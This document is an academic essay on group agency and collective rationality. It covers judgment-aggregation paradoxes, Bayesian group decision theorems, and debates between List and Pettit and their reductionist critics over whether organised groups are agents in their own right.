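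A group could also let one person decide. If it adopts a chair's judgments as its own, its judgments will be as consistent as the chair's. This violates anonymity, and the other members' views no longer make a difference. In a milder version, someone has authority only to resolve contradictions, and the members can appeal. List and Pettit think something like this happens in companies, where the directors implicitly have the power to keep the firm's positions consistent, though the shareholders can revolt.

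Groups whose members think alike may need none of these devices. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that the problem disappears if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. If their number is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the majority's judgments match hers and are consistent if hers are. The three judges can't form such a line because each is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends. Discussion may bring members closer to such an arrangement, but a group can't rely on this for every question it will face.

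Finally, a group can leave some questions open. List and Pettit report that a group deciding *k* questions will never contradict itself if it accepts a proposition only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then oppose each accepted proposition. Even if each proposition has different opponents, together they can't make up the whole group, so at least one member accepts everything the group accepts. Since that member's judgments are consistent, so are the group's. With three questions the threshold is above two-thirds, so the three judges would have to be unanimous. They don't all agree on any of the questions, so the court would leave all three undecided.

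### Preferences that go round in a circle

Besides consistent yes-or-no judgments, economists usually require an agent to have preferences that form a ranking. A group's preferences may not form one, even if each member's do.

Suppose that the judges hold a vote on how to repair their contradiction. Call the options *liable*, *no breach* and *no duty*. Each judge ranks his own view first, but they differ about the second-best option:

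| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | liable | no breach | no duty |
| Judge 2 | no breach | no duty | liable |
| Judge 3 | no duty | liable | no breach |

Majorities prefer *liable* to *no breach* (judges 1 and 3), *no breach* to *no duty* (judges 1 and 2), and *no duty* to *liable* (judges 2 and 3). These preferences form a Condorcet cycle. If the court compares two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the option that enters last always wins, so the order of votes again determines the result.

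Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that the difficulty is not limited to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule turns every possible combination of members' rankings into a group ranking. Suppose also that the rule respects unanimous preferences, and that the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that such a rule always follows the strict preferences of one particular member. List and Pettit compare their own theorem with Arrow's. In both, a rule that settles each question separately cannot guarantee that the answers will be consistent.

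Rankings, however, leave out how strongly people prefer one thing to another and how likely they think the possible outcomes are. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a number, called a utility, to each outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability multiplied by the utility of the option's outcome in that state. A rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Because expected utilities are numbers, the agent's preferences can't be circular.

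Groups can meet this standard if their members agree about the probabilities. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, provided that the group satisfies the Pareto principle, which requires it to go along with its members' unanimous preferences. With two members, this means that

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + a constant.

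If two options give every member the same expected utility, all the members are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. This means the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. A coin toss between two options has an expected utility exactly halfway between theirs, both for each member and for the group, and the expected utility of any other lottery is likewise an average weighted by probability. The proof concludes that the group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant. The theorem shows that a group can maximise expected utility, but it doesn't determine how much weight each member should get.

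### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's result does not hold when the members disagree about the probabilities. Suppose two people are considering a joint bet on some event, and refusing it is worth 0 to each of them. The first thinks the event is likely and wants it to happen, while the second thinks it is unlikely and wants it not to happen.

| | Probability of the event | Value if it happens | Value if it doesn't | Expected value of the bet |
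|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | +10 | −10 | 9 − 1 = +8 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | −10 | +10 | −1 + 9 = +8 |
| Group, by averaging | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both members strongly prefer the bet to refusing it. The group with their average beliefs and average values is indifferent.

Unequal weights help with this bet but not in general. If Member 1 gets three-quarters of the weight for both beliefs and values, the group gives the event a probability of 0.7 and values it at +5 and its absence at −5. The bet is then worth +2, so the group accepts it. But suppose the event is instead worth +1 to Member 1 and −1 to Member 2, and its absence is worth −8 to Member 1 and +8 to Member 2. Member 1 expects 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, and Member 2 expects −0.1 + 7.2 = +7.1, so both still want the bet. The group, however, values the event at +0.5 and its absence at −4, so it expects 0.35 − 1.2 = −0.85 and refuses.

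Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, show that no other formula solves the problem. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief all its members share and never chooses an option when another would be better for everyone. They prove that, under these assumptions, the group's beliefs must be those of one member, whatever the others believe.

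Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995. Dietrich (2021) summarises it in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* as showing that a group whose members have different beliefs cannot both maximise expected utility and satisfy the Pareto principle. A group that copies one member can do both, so Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler describe the impossibility as arising when the group must satisfy the Pareto principle and have no dictator.

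It is not obvious that the group should give up expected utility rather than the Pareto principle. Mongin himself came to think that the principle was at fault, because people can agree on an option for incompatible reasons, which he called "spurious unanimity". The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of people who agree to go to war because both sides are confident. Dietrich describes citizens who all want their state to leave a union, some because they want it open to the world and expect leaving to achieve this, and others because they want it isolated and expect leaving to do that instead. At least one side is wrong about the consequences, so their agreement is weak evidence that leaving would be good for the group. Likewise, the two people in the betting example would no longer both want the bet if they came to agree on the probability of the event, whatever the figure.

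This reply is persuasive when the group's task is to find out what would be best. It is weaker when the members have a right to decide for themselves, since two adults may reasonably object if their partnership refuses a bet they both want to make.

In 2004, Gilboa and colleagues proved that a group can maximise expected utility if it has to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when they agree on the probabilities of the relevant events. The group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs. Averaging is therefore possible under this condition, but the proof doesn't cover how the group should respond to new evidence.

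### What happens when the group learns something

Dietrich argues that a rational agent must also revise its beliefs correctly. In Bayesian theory, an agent that learns some states of the world are impossible sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others in proportion. A group that averages its members' beliefs violates this rule.

In his example, two gentlemen have to decide whether to fight a duel. There are three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or they are equally strong but the second has a better weapon. The second man would win in the last two cases. The first man gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The group's averages are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. They then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon.

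If the group updates its own beliefs, the probability that the first man is stronger becomes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. But if each gentleman updates first and the group then averages their new beliefs, the probability is only about 0.72. This difference changes the decision, because with Dietrich's values the expected utility of a duel is about +0.08 on the first calculation and −0.19 on the second, while not fighting is worth 0. The group's plans for responding to the news would therefore conflict with what it prefers once the news arrives. Dietrich notes that someone could exploit such a group by offering it a series of bets that together guarantee it a loss.

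Geometric averaging avoids this problem. With equal weights, the group multiplies the two members' probabilities for each state, takes the square root and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the duel this gives about 0.51, 0.12 and 0.37. After the news, the probability that the first man is stronger is about 0.80, whether the group updates before or after it combines the beliefs. The order doesn't matter because the ratio between the group's probabilities for two states depends only on the members' own ratios for those states. Learning that the third state is impossible doesn't change either man's ratio between the first two states, so it doesn't change the group's.

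Dietrich proves that this is essentially the only solution. If a group maximises expected utility, updates correctly, responds continuously to its members' attitudes and follows their unanimous preferences whenever they share all their beliefs, it must add up their utilities and average their beliefs geometrically. The theorem doesn't cover the case with exactly two states. In his example, each gentleman initially wants to fight, but both methods of averaging imply that they shouldn't, so the group still overrides its members. Geometric averaging also gives dogmatic members considerable power. If one member gives a state a probability of zero, and his beliefs have any weight, the group must do the same.

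### Agents composed of agents

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, argued in 2025 that a single maximiser of expected utility is too restrictive a model for a group of agents. He wants a scale-free theory of agency, which would describe an agent and the agents that compose it in the same terms. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for something similar and objects to theories in which agents vote and the result is a "contract", because a contract is not the same type of thing as the agents who voted.

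Ngo imagines that Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every extra slice equally. If they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cake to whoever has more weight. If their weights are equal, it won't care who gets the cake, so a tiny inducement could lead it to give everything to one of them. It can't value fairness between them for its own sake. The example depends on every slice having equal value, because a weighted sum would usually favour dividing the cake if each extra slice were worth less than the one before. A further objection is that if two agents can strike any bargain they like, they should choose one where neither could do better without the other doing worse, and such bargains amount to maximising a weighted sum. Ngo replies that real agents can't make any bargain they like. They may lie about what they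 want, and whoever discovers that he will get nothing has a reason to break the deal.

Ngo's alternative, coalitional agency, keeps the parts separate and gives them reasons to cooperate honestly. They bet on predictions in a market, bid for the right to carry out plans and vote on goals. The market prices can then count as the beliefs of the whole, and the vote results as its goals. A market has an advantage over a ballot because traders who profit from inconsistent prices tend to remove the inconsistency. Ngo conjectures that rational agents who bargained over how to decide together would often arrive at something like this arrangement, but he has not proved it and calls the work tentative.

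*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) gives a more formal version of part of this programme. It represents an agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes, which stand for both what the agent predicts and what it favours. An outcome's value to an agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave it, so outcomes it considered more probable are worth more to it. The group's probabilities are a geometric average of its members' probabilities, and a member benefits if it expects more value under the group's probabilities than under its own.

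Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging can never benefit some members without harming others. Geometric averaging can't either when there are only two possible outcomes and two members who disagree. Suppose two friends can go to the park or the pub, and the second gives the park a higher probability than the first does. The combined probability lies between theirs. It is higher than the first friend's, which benefits her only if she already favoured the park, and lower than the second friend's, which benefits him only if he favoured the pub. These conditions can't both hold, because he gives the park a higher probability than she does.

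With three or more outcomes, everyone can benefit. Suppose both friends give the park 0.6. The first gives the pub 0.3999 and the cinema 0.0001, and the second swaps those two numbers. Geometric averaging raises the park to about 0.98 and almost eliminates the pub and the cinema, because each is strongly opposed by one friend. By this measure, each friend's expected value rises from about −0.67 to −0.60.

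The result depends on treating predictions as wishes. Lee and colleagues apply it to the parts of neural networks, which are trained with rewards for giving high probability to the right output. The assumption fits people less well, since a judge may be certain that a higher court will overturn her ruling but not want it to. Still, the example shows that people who disagree can sometimes combine their attitudes in a way that benefits all of them, if the rule for combining them takes account of what they have in common.

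### Consistency as a matter of organisation

These theorems prove only that a group can't be consistent while also meeting certain other conditions, and organised groups routinely give up some of those conditions. For example, a court can treat some questions as premises, a party can keep a record of what it has decided, and a company can authorise its directors to resolve conflicts. Two people on a walk have none of these arrangements, but they hardly need them because they make so few connected decisions. A committee that votes on each question separately and never looks at the results together may need them badly.

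A group therefore has to organise itself to be consistent, and it can succeed to a greater or lesser degree. Carol Rovane holds that a single person's rational unity also has to be achieved through effort, so groups and people may differ less in this respect than they seem to. A group that makes the effort will sometimes have to adopt a view that most of its members reject, or even one that none of them holds, as the company that gave up its pay rise did. Whether this makes the group something more than its members is a further question.

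## Could everything said of a group be said of its members instead?

The three workers who owned a company together all opposed giving up their pay rise, but the company gave it up anyway. A realist about group agents takes this as a sign that the company has a view of its own. A reducer answers that three people agreed on a voting rule, voted honestly on three questions and got a result that none of them wanted. The realist and the reducer agree about what happened but disagree about whether the reducer's description leaves anything out.

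### Persons by fiction and by authority

Medieval lawyers faced this problem when they had to decide what a church body could own, owe or be punished for. In the 1240s Pope Innocent IV, a canon lawyer, treated a body such as a cathedral chapter as a *persona ficta*, a person by fiction. It could hold property and go to court as if it were one person, but the Church could not excommunicate it, because it had no soul and only the clergy who belonged to it could sin.

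In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes argued that a crowd becomes one person when its members authorise somebody to speak and act for them. This may be one man or an assembly, in which the majority speaks for all. The group then exists, but the mind behind its words is a ruler's or a majority's. Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013) recounts that Pettit calls this view a "redundant realism", because we could express everything it implies about the group by talking about individuals. Pettit also rejects the opposite tradition, which he traces to Hegel's influence, because he finds it mysterious that some further force could animate the members and turn them into a single agent. He and List want an account in which a group contains only people but has a mind that we can't describe just by describing theirs.

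Their argument against Hobbes is the discursive dilemma. An assembly that always follows the majority can contradict itself, so there may be no individual, or fixed set of individuals, whose consistent views are the group's.

### How the group's views depend on the members'

One set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does too. List and Pettit accept that a group's attitudes supervene on what its members contribute. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), they argue that in a rational group this dependence must generally be "setwise", meaning that the group's judgments depend on the members' whole sets of judgments. If it were "proposition-wise", the group's judgment on each proposition would depend only on the members' judgments on that same proposition.

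The court in the contract case shows the difference if it votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them. Given the judges' original views, it holds the defendant liable. Now suppose that Judges 2 and 3, who each accepted one premise, come to accept neither. Both still think she isn't liable, as they did before, but the court now changes its verdict and finds her not liable. So its verdict doesn't supervene on the judges' views about liability, though it does supervene on their views about duty and breach. List and Pettit point out that under this procedure the members' judgments on the premises are enough to determine everything the group thinks, while their judgments on the conclusion are neither sufficient nor necessary.

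We also can't work out each judge's views from the verdict. Each judge can answer yes or no on each of the two premises, which gives four combinations per judge and 64 for three judges. The court finds the defendant liable in 16 of the 64, and in six of those 16 most of the judges think she isn't liable.

However, the base must include more than the members' present judgments. The same three judges reach a different verdict if they vote on liability directly, so the base must include the rule they follow. A party that honours its old resolutions also depends on the votes of people who have since left. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* doubts that even setwise supervenience is necessary, and suggests that regular feedback between a group's rationality and some of its members' dispositions is probably enough to make group agency unmysterious.

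*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit can't validly infer from setwise supervenience that the collective agent isn't redundant. List and Pettit note that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief in one proposition often depends on what members think about other propositions. They conclude that facts about the group don't readily reduce to facts about individuals and can't be predicted from them. But anyone who knows the court's rule and the judges' views on the premises can quickly work out the verdict. A restaurant bill likewise depends on everything the table ordered, but it is still predictable.

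List and Pettit call their case for autonomy "epistemological". It rests on the difficulty of deriving a group's attitudes from its members' attitudes, which they compare to the difficulty of predicting a person's actions from her neurons. If autonomy depends on this difficulty, redundancy is a matter of degree. It is easy to derive the attitudes of a committee of three and perhaps hopeless to derive those of a corporation with thousands of employees.

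Townsend raises a different doubt, about whether the contradiction belongs to the group at all. A television station asks three viewers whether a diving event should replace one of two programmes. Most want the diving shown, but most want to keep the first programme and most want to keep the second. Nobody would call the viewers irrational, because each majority consists of different people, who simply disagree. Calling the judges collectively irrational, but not the viewers, seems to assume that the court is already a single subject. Pettit can answer that the judges share the intention to apply the law together, which contradictory findings would defeat. Townsend accepts that this explains why the judges feel pressure to be consistent, but he doubts that a collective can respond to the pressure without already being an agent. Pettit's answer also helps the reducer, since it explains the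 pressure entirely by what individual judges intend.

### The argument from indispensability

List has a more direct argument for realism, with two premises:

1. We can't make sense of how certain organised groups behave unless we ascribe intentional agency to them.
2. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.

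We therefore have a provisional justification for assuming that these groups really are agents. To support premise 1, List cites the rational-actor models of firms and states, including games in which the United States and the Soviet Union are the players. He remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. He thinks it doesn't matter if the firm's members disagree about its aims, as long as observers still need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does. To support premise 2, he compares physics, where we accept gravity and electromagnetic fields because we can't explain certain phenomena without them. The justification is provisional because scientists may revise their theories, and we may have special reasons to distrust a particular theory.

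The widespread use of models that treat groups as agents doesn't establish premise 1, because a useful model may be dispensable. International-relations theorists commonly treat states as agents, but Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, says they usually regard this as a helpful abstraction from the individuals who make the decisions. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, adds that a theory must beat its rivals before we accept the entities it mentions. The best-established theories in physics have no serious rivals, whereas social science has many individualist theories, which explain large events by the actions of people who pursue their own ends and may not have the larger result in mind. Roth also objects that Pettit never says which theory of groups is supposed to be indispensable.

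Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "indispensable" means. In a weaker sense, economists may find it indispensable to treat a firm as one agent because they can't interview 50,000 employees, though someone with more time and information might not need to. In a stronger sense, something is indispensable if anyone who wants to explain the phenomena needs it, as electromagnetic fields are supposed to be. List's examples mostly support premise 1 in the weaker sense, but premise 2 is safest in the stronger one. He could reply that the stronger sense is too demanding, since a physicist with unlimited time could describe a glacier molecule by molecule, and that doesn't make us doubt that glaciers exist.

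Roth suggests that Pettit may have a practical kind of indispensability in mind. People who want their court or party to achieve something must keep its judgments consistent. They face this need as participants, so this version of the argument doesn't depend on the success of any social theory. It does require an account of why it is rational for each member to go along with a group decision she thinks is wrong. It also leaves room for reduction, because if the members' own efforts fully explain the group's consistency, we don't need a group mind to explain it.

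### Members who vote with an eye to the result

Moen's objection starts from a principle that List and Pettit accept, that we should ascribe to a system no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness than we need to understand its behaviour. He agrees that majority judgments can conflict and that a group may have to adopt a view few of its members hold. But he denies that this gives the group itself control over its judgments, because someone decides which questions go to a vote, and the voters can misstate their views to get what they want.

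His argument can explain the court's verdict. Judges 2 and 3 both think the defendant isn't liable, yet their votes on the premises make her liable. According to Moen, each must care most about a premise. Judge 2 wants the court to find a duty, and Judge 3 wants it to find a breach. If they had cared most about the verdict, both would have voted against both premises. The same reasoning applies if the court votes on liability alone. Judges 2 and 3 will then vote honestly against liability if they care most about the verdict. If they each care most about a premise, they will vote for liability, because that verdict commits the court to both premises.

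| | Judges 2 and 3 each care most about a premise | Judges 2 and 3 care most about the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Court votes on the premises | liable | not liable |
| Court votes on the verdict | liable | not liable |

The two rows are the same, so Moen concludes that the members' preferences, not the procedure, determine the outcome. A realist who treats the procedure as the group's reflective mind misses this.

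This conclusion holds only if the two judges have the same kind of priority. Suppose Judge 2 cares most about the verdict and Judge 3 about the finding of a breach. If the court votes on the premises, Judge 2 votes strategically against the duty and the defendant is found not liable. If it votes on the verdict, Judge 3 joins Judge 1 and the defendant is found liable. The judges have the same beliefs and motives in both cases, and only the rule differs. A full explanation of the verdict must therefore include the rule as well as the motives. That isn't enough for the realist to show that the group has a mind, because people can follow a rule without the rule being a mind.

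Moen also tends to infer the voters' motives from the result. Some set of preferences would explain any result, so the explanation is informative only if we have separate evidence of what the voters wanted. He cites a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, according to which every non-dictatorial procedure with three or more possible outcomes is open to manipulation. This means only that someone could gain by manipulating the procedure in some situation, which is compatible with most people voting honestly most of the time. The three workers may have voted honestly and failed to foresee the result because they didn't know how the others would vote, which is also an explanation in terms of individuals.

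His case is stronger where the members' strategies explain something that looks baffling at the level of the group. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, describes a political party that has to decide whether to support cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. In a slightly altered version, it will support them if emissions cause global warming and the cuts are worth their cost. All three members know that emissions cause warming, but two of them are determined to stop the policy:

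| | Do emissions cause warming? | Are the cuts worth it? | Support the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | believes yes, votes no | no | no |
| Member C | believes yes, votes no | no | no |
| Party | no | no | no |

If B and C care only about stopping the policy, voting against both premises can't hurt them and protects them if another member changes his mind about the cost. As a result, the party denies a fact that every member believes. An observer can easily explain this error by looking at B's and C's motives, but not by treating the party as a single agent with access to the evidence.

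List and Pettit know that members may vote strategically, and they want groups to be organised so that members do best by voting honestly. They show that this happens if the group treats each question independently and extra support for a proposition never turns acceptance into rejection. They also suggest that members could learn to care more about the reasons than the outcome, perhaps because they want one another's esteem. Moen replies that the questions people care about are often connected, which rules out the first solution except in lucky cases, and that the second relies on people behaving better than most do.

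Moen also uses strategic voting to reject the comparison between a group's members and a brain's neurons. Linda, who doesn't want to consume less, may tell herself that emissions are harmless, but there are no smaller agents inside her who know better and outvote the rest. If Ngo is right that a single mind can be a coalition of agents, this contrast is less sharp. Moen's argument is also weaker against ant colonies, because ants don't vote strategically.

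### Roles, proxies and coordinated hunters

Groups also act without voting. For example, a company files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017) explains such cases by saying that, under the right conditions, an act by one person or group counts as an act by another. A spokesman's words count as an organisation's announcement, and when the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it.

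The right conditions come from rules that people collectively accept. These rules create roles such as judge, senator and lawyer, and determine whose acts count as whose. For Ludwig, "the Supreme Court", like "the President", describes whoever fills the relevant roles. A court can therefore overrule its own decision after all its judges have changed, as long as the rules that define their roles stay in force. *The Architecture of Collective Action* (2020) sets out the structure of his theory, in which individual action explains what people do together, and this in turn explains what institutions do. In *From plural to institutional agency*, Ludwig argues that the agency of individuals fully accounts for institutional action.

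His theory works best for acts, which have a time, a place and someone who performs them. It works less well for beliefs. A company's assumption that oil will stay cheap may guide its plans for years, although nobody ever announced it on the company's behalf. To find this belief in individuals, we would have to search the plans of many people in many roles, some of whom may privately doubt it. In a dissertation that favours role-based accounts, Gab objects that they don't explain enough about how a role relates to the person who holds it. A senator's vote counts as the Senate's business whether she casts it from duty or to please a donor, but only her own reasons explain why she cast it.

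Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, draws on evolution to explain how individuals came to coordinate in this way. According to the psychologist Michael Tomasello, early humans had to hunt together or starve about two million years ago, so they learned to form a common goal with partners they knew, each with a role in the hunt. Chimpanzees, by contrast, seem to coordinate their movements while each tries to catch the prey for itself. About 150,000 years ago, groups grew too large for everyone to know each other, and people learned to rely on conventions that held for any member of their culture. Spiegel describes the resulting norms as combinations of individual intentions. On this view, "Russia" and "Facebook" are convenient names for synchronised individuals, and List and Pettit mistake a way of describing those individuals for an additional being.

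Tomasello's hypothesis explains why humans can form companies at all, but it doesn't explain why a particular company closed a particular factory. The small hunting parties it describes are also poor test cases, since List and Pettit don't count people as a group agent merely because they act together. Spiegel accepts that a full description in terms of individuals may be extremely complicated, but expects future research to make it more feasible. Reduction remains a reasonable hope until somebody provides such a description for a large organisation.

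Spiegel compares talk of groups to thermodynamics, whose laws are simpler to use than those of statistical mechanics but reduce to them. A realist about group agents can use the comparison equally well, because gases still have temperatures even though physicists have explained temperature by the motion of molecules. A successful reduction would likewise show that group agents are redundant without showing that they don't exist.

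### Are group agents fictions?

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, answers three versions of the charge that they don't.

People who see group agents as expressive fictions think we ascribe attitudes to groups only metaphorically, as when a journalist calls the bond market nervous. Anthony Quinton held that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. Pettit accepts that calling the bond market nervous is a metaphor, but points out that an organised group can hold a view that most of its members reject. This defeats Quinton's proposal but not Moen's account, on which the members' aims as well as their beliefs explain the group's view.

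If group agents are pragmatic fictions, the agency really belongs to whoever represents the group, as Hobbes thought. This is plainly true under a dictator. Pettit replies that in other groups, majorities can't give the group a consistent set of views. But on Moen's account, several people each influence the result and none controls it alone, so the inconsistency of majorities doesn't undermine his account.

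On the remaining view, group agents are theoretical fictions, useful in models but absent from the world. Drawing on Dennett, Pettit replies that anything we can reliably interpret as an agent is one, so its agency is not fictional. Moen objects that this is not enough if we can understand the group as well or better by interpreting its members, as with the party that denied global warming. Pettit's answer therefore depends on whether successful interpretation suffices for agency, which is a large question in its own right.

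His answers therefore don't meet Moen's objection. They refute the views that a group's attitudes are a sum of its members' attitudes or are those of a spokesman, but Moen holds neither view. Yet Moen concludes that group agents are fictions, and his argument, even if it succeeds in every case, shows only that they are redundant. Explaining how gears move a clock's hands doesn't show that there is no clock. If judges, votes and rules together form a system that meets List's three conditions for agency, an account of the judges explains how the system meets them. The principle of parsimony forbids us to add another mind to do what the judges already do, but it doesn't forbid us to count that system as an agent.

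### Made of people, explained by people

Reducers often run together three claims that need separate support.

List and Pettit agree with their critics that groups are made only of people. Only someone who believes in a force that animates groups would deny this, although we may have to count the rules people follow and the records they keep as parts of a group too.

Even if groups are made up only of individuals, it doesn't follow that we can always explain what a group does by explaining what individuals do. Ludwig and Spiegel argue that we can, which is plausible in principle if we include rules, past members and outsiders with authority over the group. If they are wrong, that still wouldn't show that groups have minds. Stoutland notes that some philosophers reject reduction but still ascribe social intentions only to the members, as Searle does with we-intentions.

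The hardest claim to defend is that the individual explanation is always as good as the group explanation. Moen himself grants that coarse and fine explanations can complement each other, a view that Frank Jackson and Pettit defended in 1992. An individual explanation is short and complete for two people on a walk or a committee of three, but for a corporation it may include too much. Suppose an airline matches a rival's fare cut. The minutes of a meeting explain why these managers chose to match it that day. If any other managers would have done the same, most of the details in the minutes made no difference, and it is more helpful to say that the airline wanted to keep its share of the route.

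A reducer can make the individual account more general by appealing to roles, saying that anyone in that post with those incentives would have matched the price cut. But if ten airlines with different boards, bonus schemes and voting rules all match it, the reducer needs ten explanations where the goal of keeping market share provides one. How often firms behave this alike is an empirical question, and the better kind of explanation may vary even within one firm. Its goals may be the easiest way to explain its prices, while its public statements about the climate may make sense only to someone who knows what each director wanted.

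## Is it enough that a group behaves like an agent, or must its inner workings fit too?

When critics called group agents fictions, Pettit replied that anything we can reliably interpret as an agent is one. If he is right, it doesn't matter how judges, managers or ants produce their group's behavior, as long as the group behaves in the right way. Many philosophers find this too generous, since a puppet can behave just like a person, and they want to examine a group's inner workings before calling it an agent.

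### The intentional stance

Pettit's reply draws on Dennett, who distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent: we work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act to satisfy those wants in light of those beliefs. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often do so by assuming that it wants to win and sees the threats on the board.

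Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. On his view, which philosophers call interpretationism, a thing has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. The view needs a restriction, because we could also predict what a lectern will do by saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the way to do so. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so the intentional stance doesn't help us predict its behaviour.

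Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, applies the strategy to organisations. If petrol prices rise, we can predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles, because it wants to avoid losses and believes that fewer people will buy them when fuel is expensive. We can also explain why a navy fires on some ships during a blockade by reading its rules of engagement, which set out when it will treat a ship as hostile. In her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen adds that an agent must have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and for which it has authority and responsibility, and she argues that organisations have one.

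Successful predictions about Ford don't by themselves tell us whose beliefs and desires we have found, because they may really be about its executives. A driver can predict that the car in front will stop at a red light without concluding that the car has beliefs, since the person driving it explains what it does. The comparison fits a company with one all-powerful owner, but it fits less well if many people shape a decision and none of them controls it, or if the prediction would hold whoever the executives were.

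### One agent in place of many

Jørgensen and colleagues turn the behavioural answer into a mathematical test. They compare a detailed model, which includes every member of a group, with a simpler model that replaces the members with one rational agent. The group is a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts what the group does, including what it would do if someone changed its situation.

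Interventions matter because a model can fit past behaviour by accident. Suppose a firm has raised its prices every spring, when demand rises. We could say that it wants profit or that it follows the calendar. Both descriptions fit its past behaviour, but they lead to different predictions if demand rises in autumn.

The test has four ingredients:

- A policy is a rule that links what a decision-maker observes to what it does.
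- A decision-maker is an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if its policy meets that standard in every possible context. The main standard is best response, which requires the policy with the highest expected utility given everything else, including other agents' policies.
- A translation links the two models. It determines which parts of the detailed model correspond to each part of the simpler one, and which changes in one correspond to which changes in the other.
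- The simpler model is a valid abstraction if it doesn't matter when we translate. We can intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the simpler model, and we must get the same probabilities.

The main illustration is a type of learning program called "actor-critic". The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction from the critic, while the critic aims for accurate predictions. Neither part aims at the reward, yet the program as a whole seems to pursue it.

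Suppose action A leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.7. The program gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad state. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for A and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for B, so the actor chooses B. If an engineer swaps the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted reward would make the same choices.

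Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds whatever the probabilities are, so the model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction. This explains why the program has an incentive to influence the state it ends up in, although a standard analysis of the two parts finds no such incentive in either. But the simpler model leaves out the critic, so it doesn't cover what would happen if an engineer tampered with the critic's predictions. The actor would follow the false predictions, and the program would no longer maximise reward.

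The test also applies to the Hi-Lo game. If Jack and Sue each give a best response to the other, they can end up both choosing High or both choosing Low. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose High for both. The one-agent model therefore leaves out the outcome where both choose Low, and Jack and Sue fail the test. They pass if each chooses assuming that the other will adapt to that choice, since both then choose High. Their goals are the same in both cases, so whether the pair counts as an agent depends on how its members reason.

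### Agents that want nothing in particular

Suppose we say that a rock values every possible outcome equally. Then whatever it does has the highest available expected utility, so it counts as a perfectly rational agent. This description never makes a false prediction, but only because it fits anything the rock could do.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy, not just behaviour, differs between at least two contexts. A simple thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but it always follows the same rule. If an electrician connected it to a cooler by mistake, it would turn the cooler on when the room was cold. An agent that wanted warmth and knew about the mistake would reverse the rule.

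This condition excludes rocks and simple thermostats, but it allows a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value. Every policy is a best response under that function, so anything with that function remains "rational" however its policy changes. A crowd of strangers whose walking habits change when the council closes a street could then pass as a non-trivial agent that doesn't care what happens. To learn anything from the test, we must also require a utility function that rules out some of the things the group could have done.

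Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if the members who together make its decision never change their policies in response to circumstances. The proof assumes that every change in the simpler model corresponds to a change in the detailed one, and that the simpler model preserves all the distinctions in the information the group acts on. Under these conditions, the members respond to the same information in the same way in every context, so the group does too.

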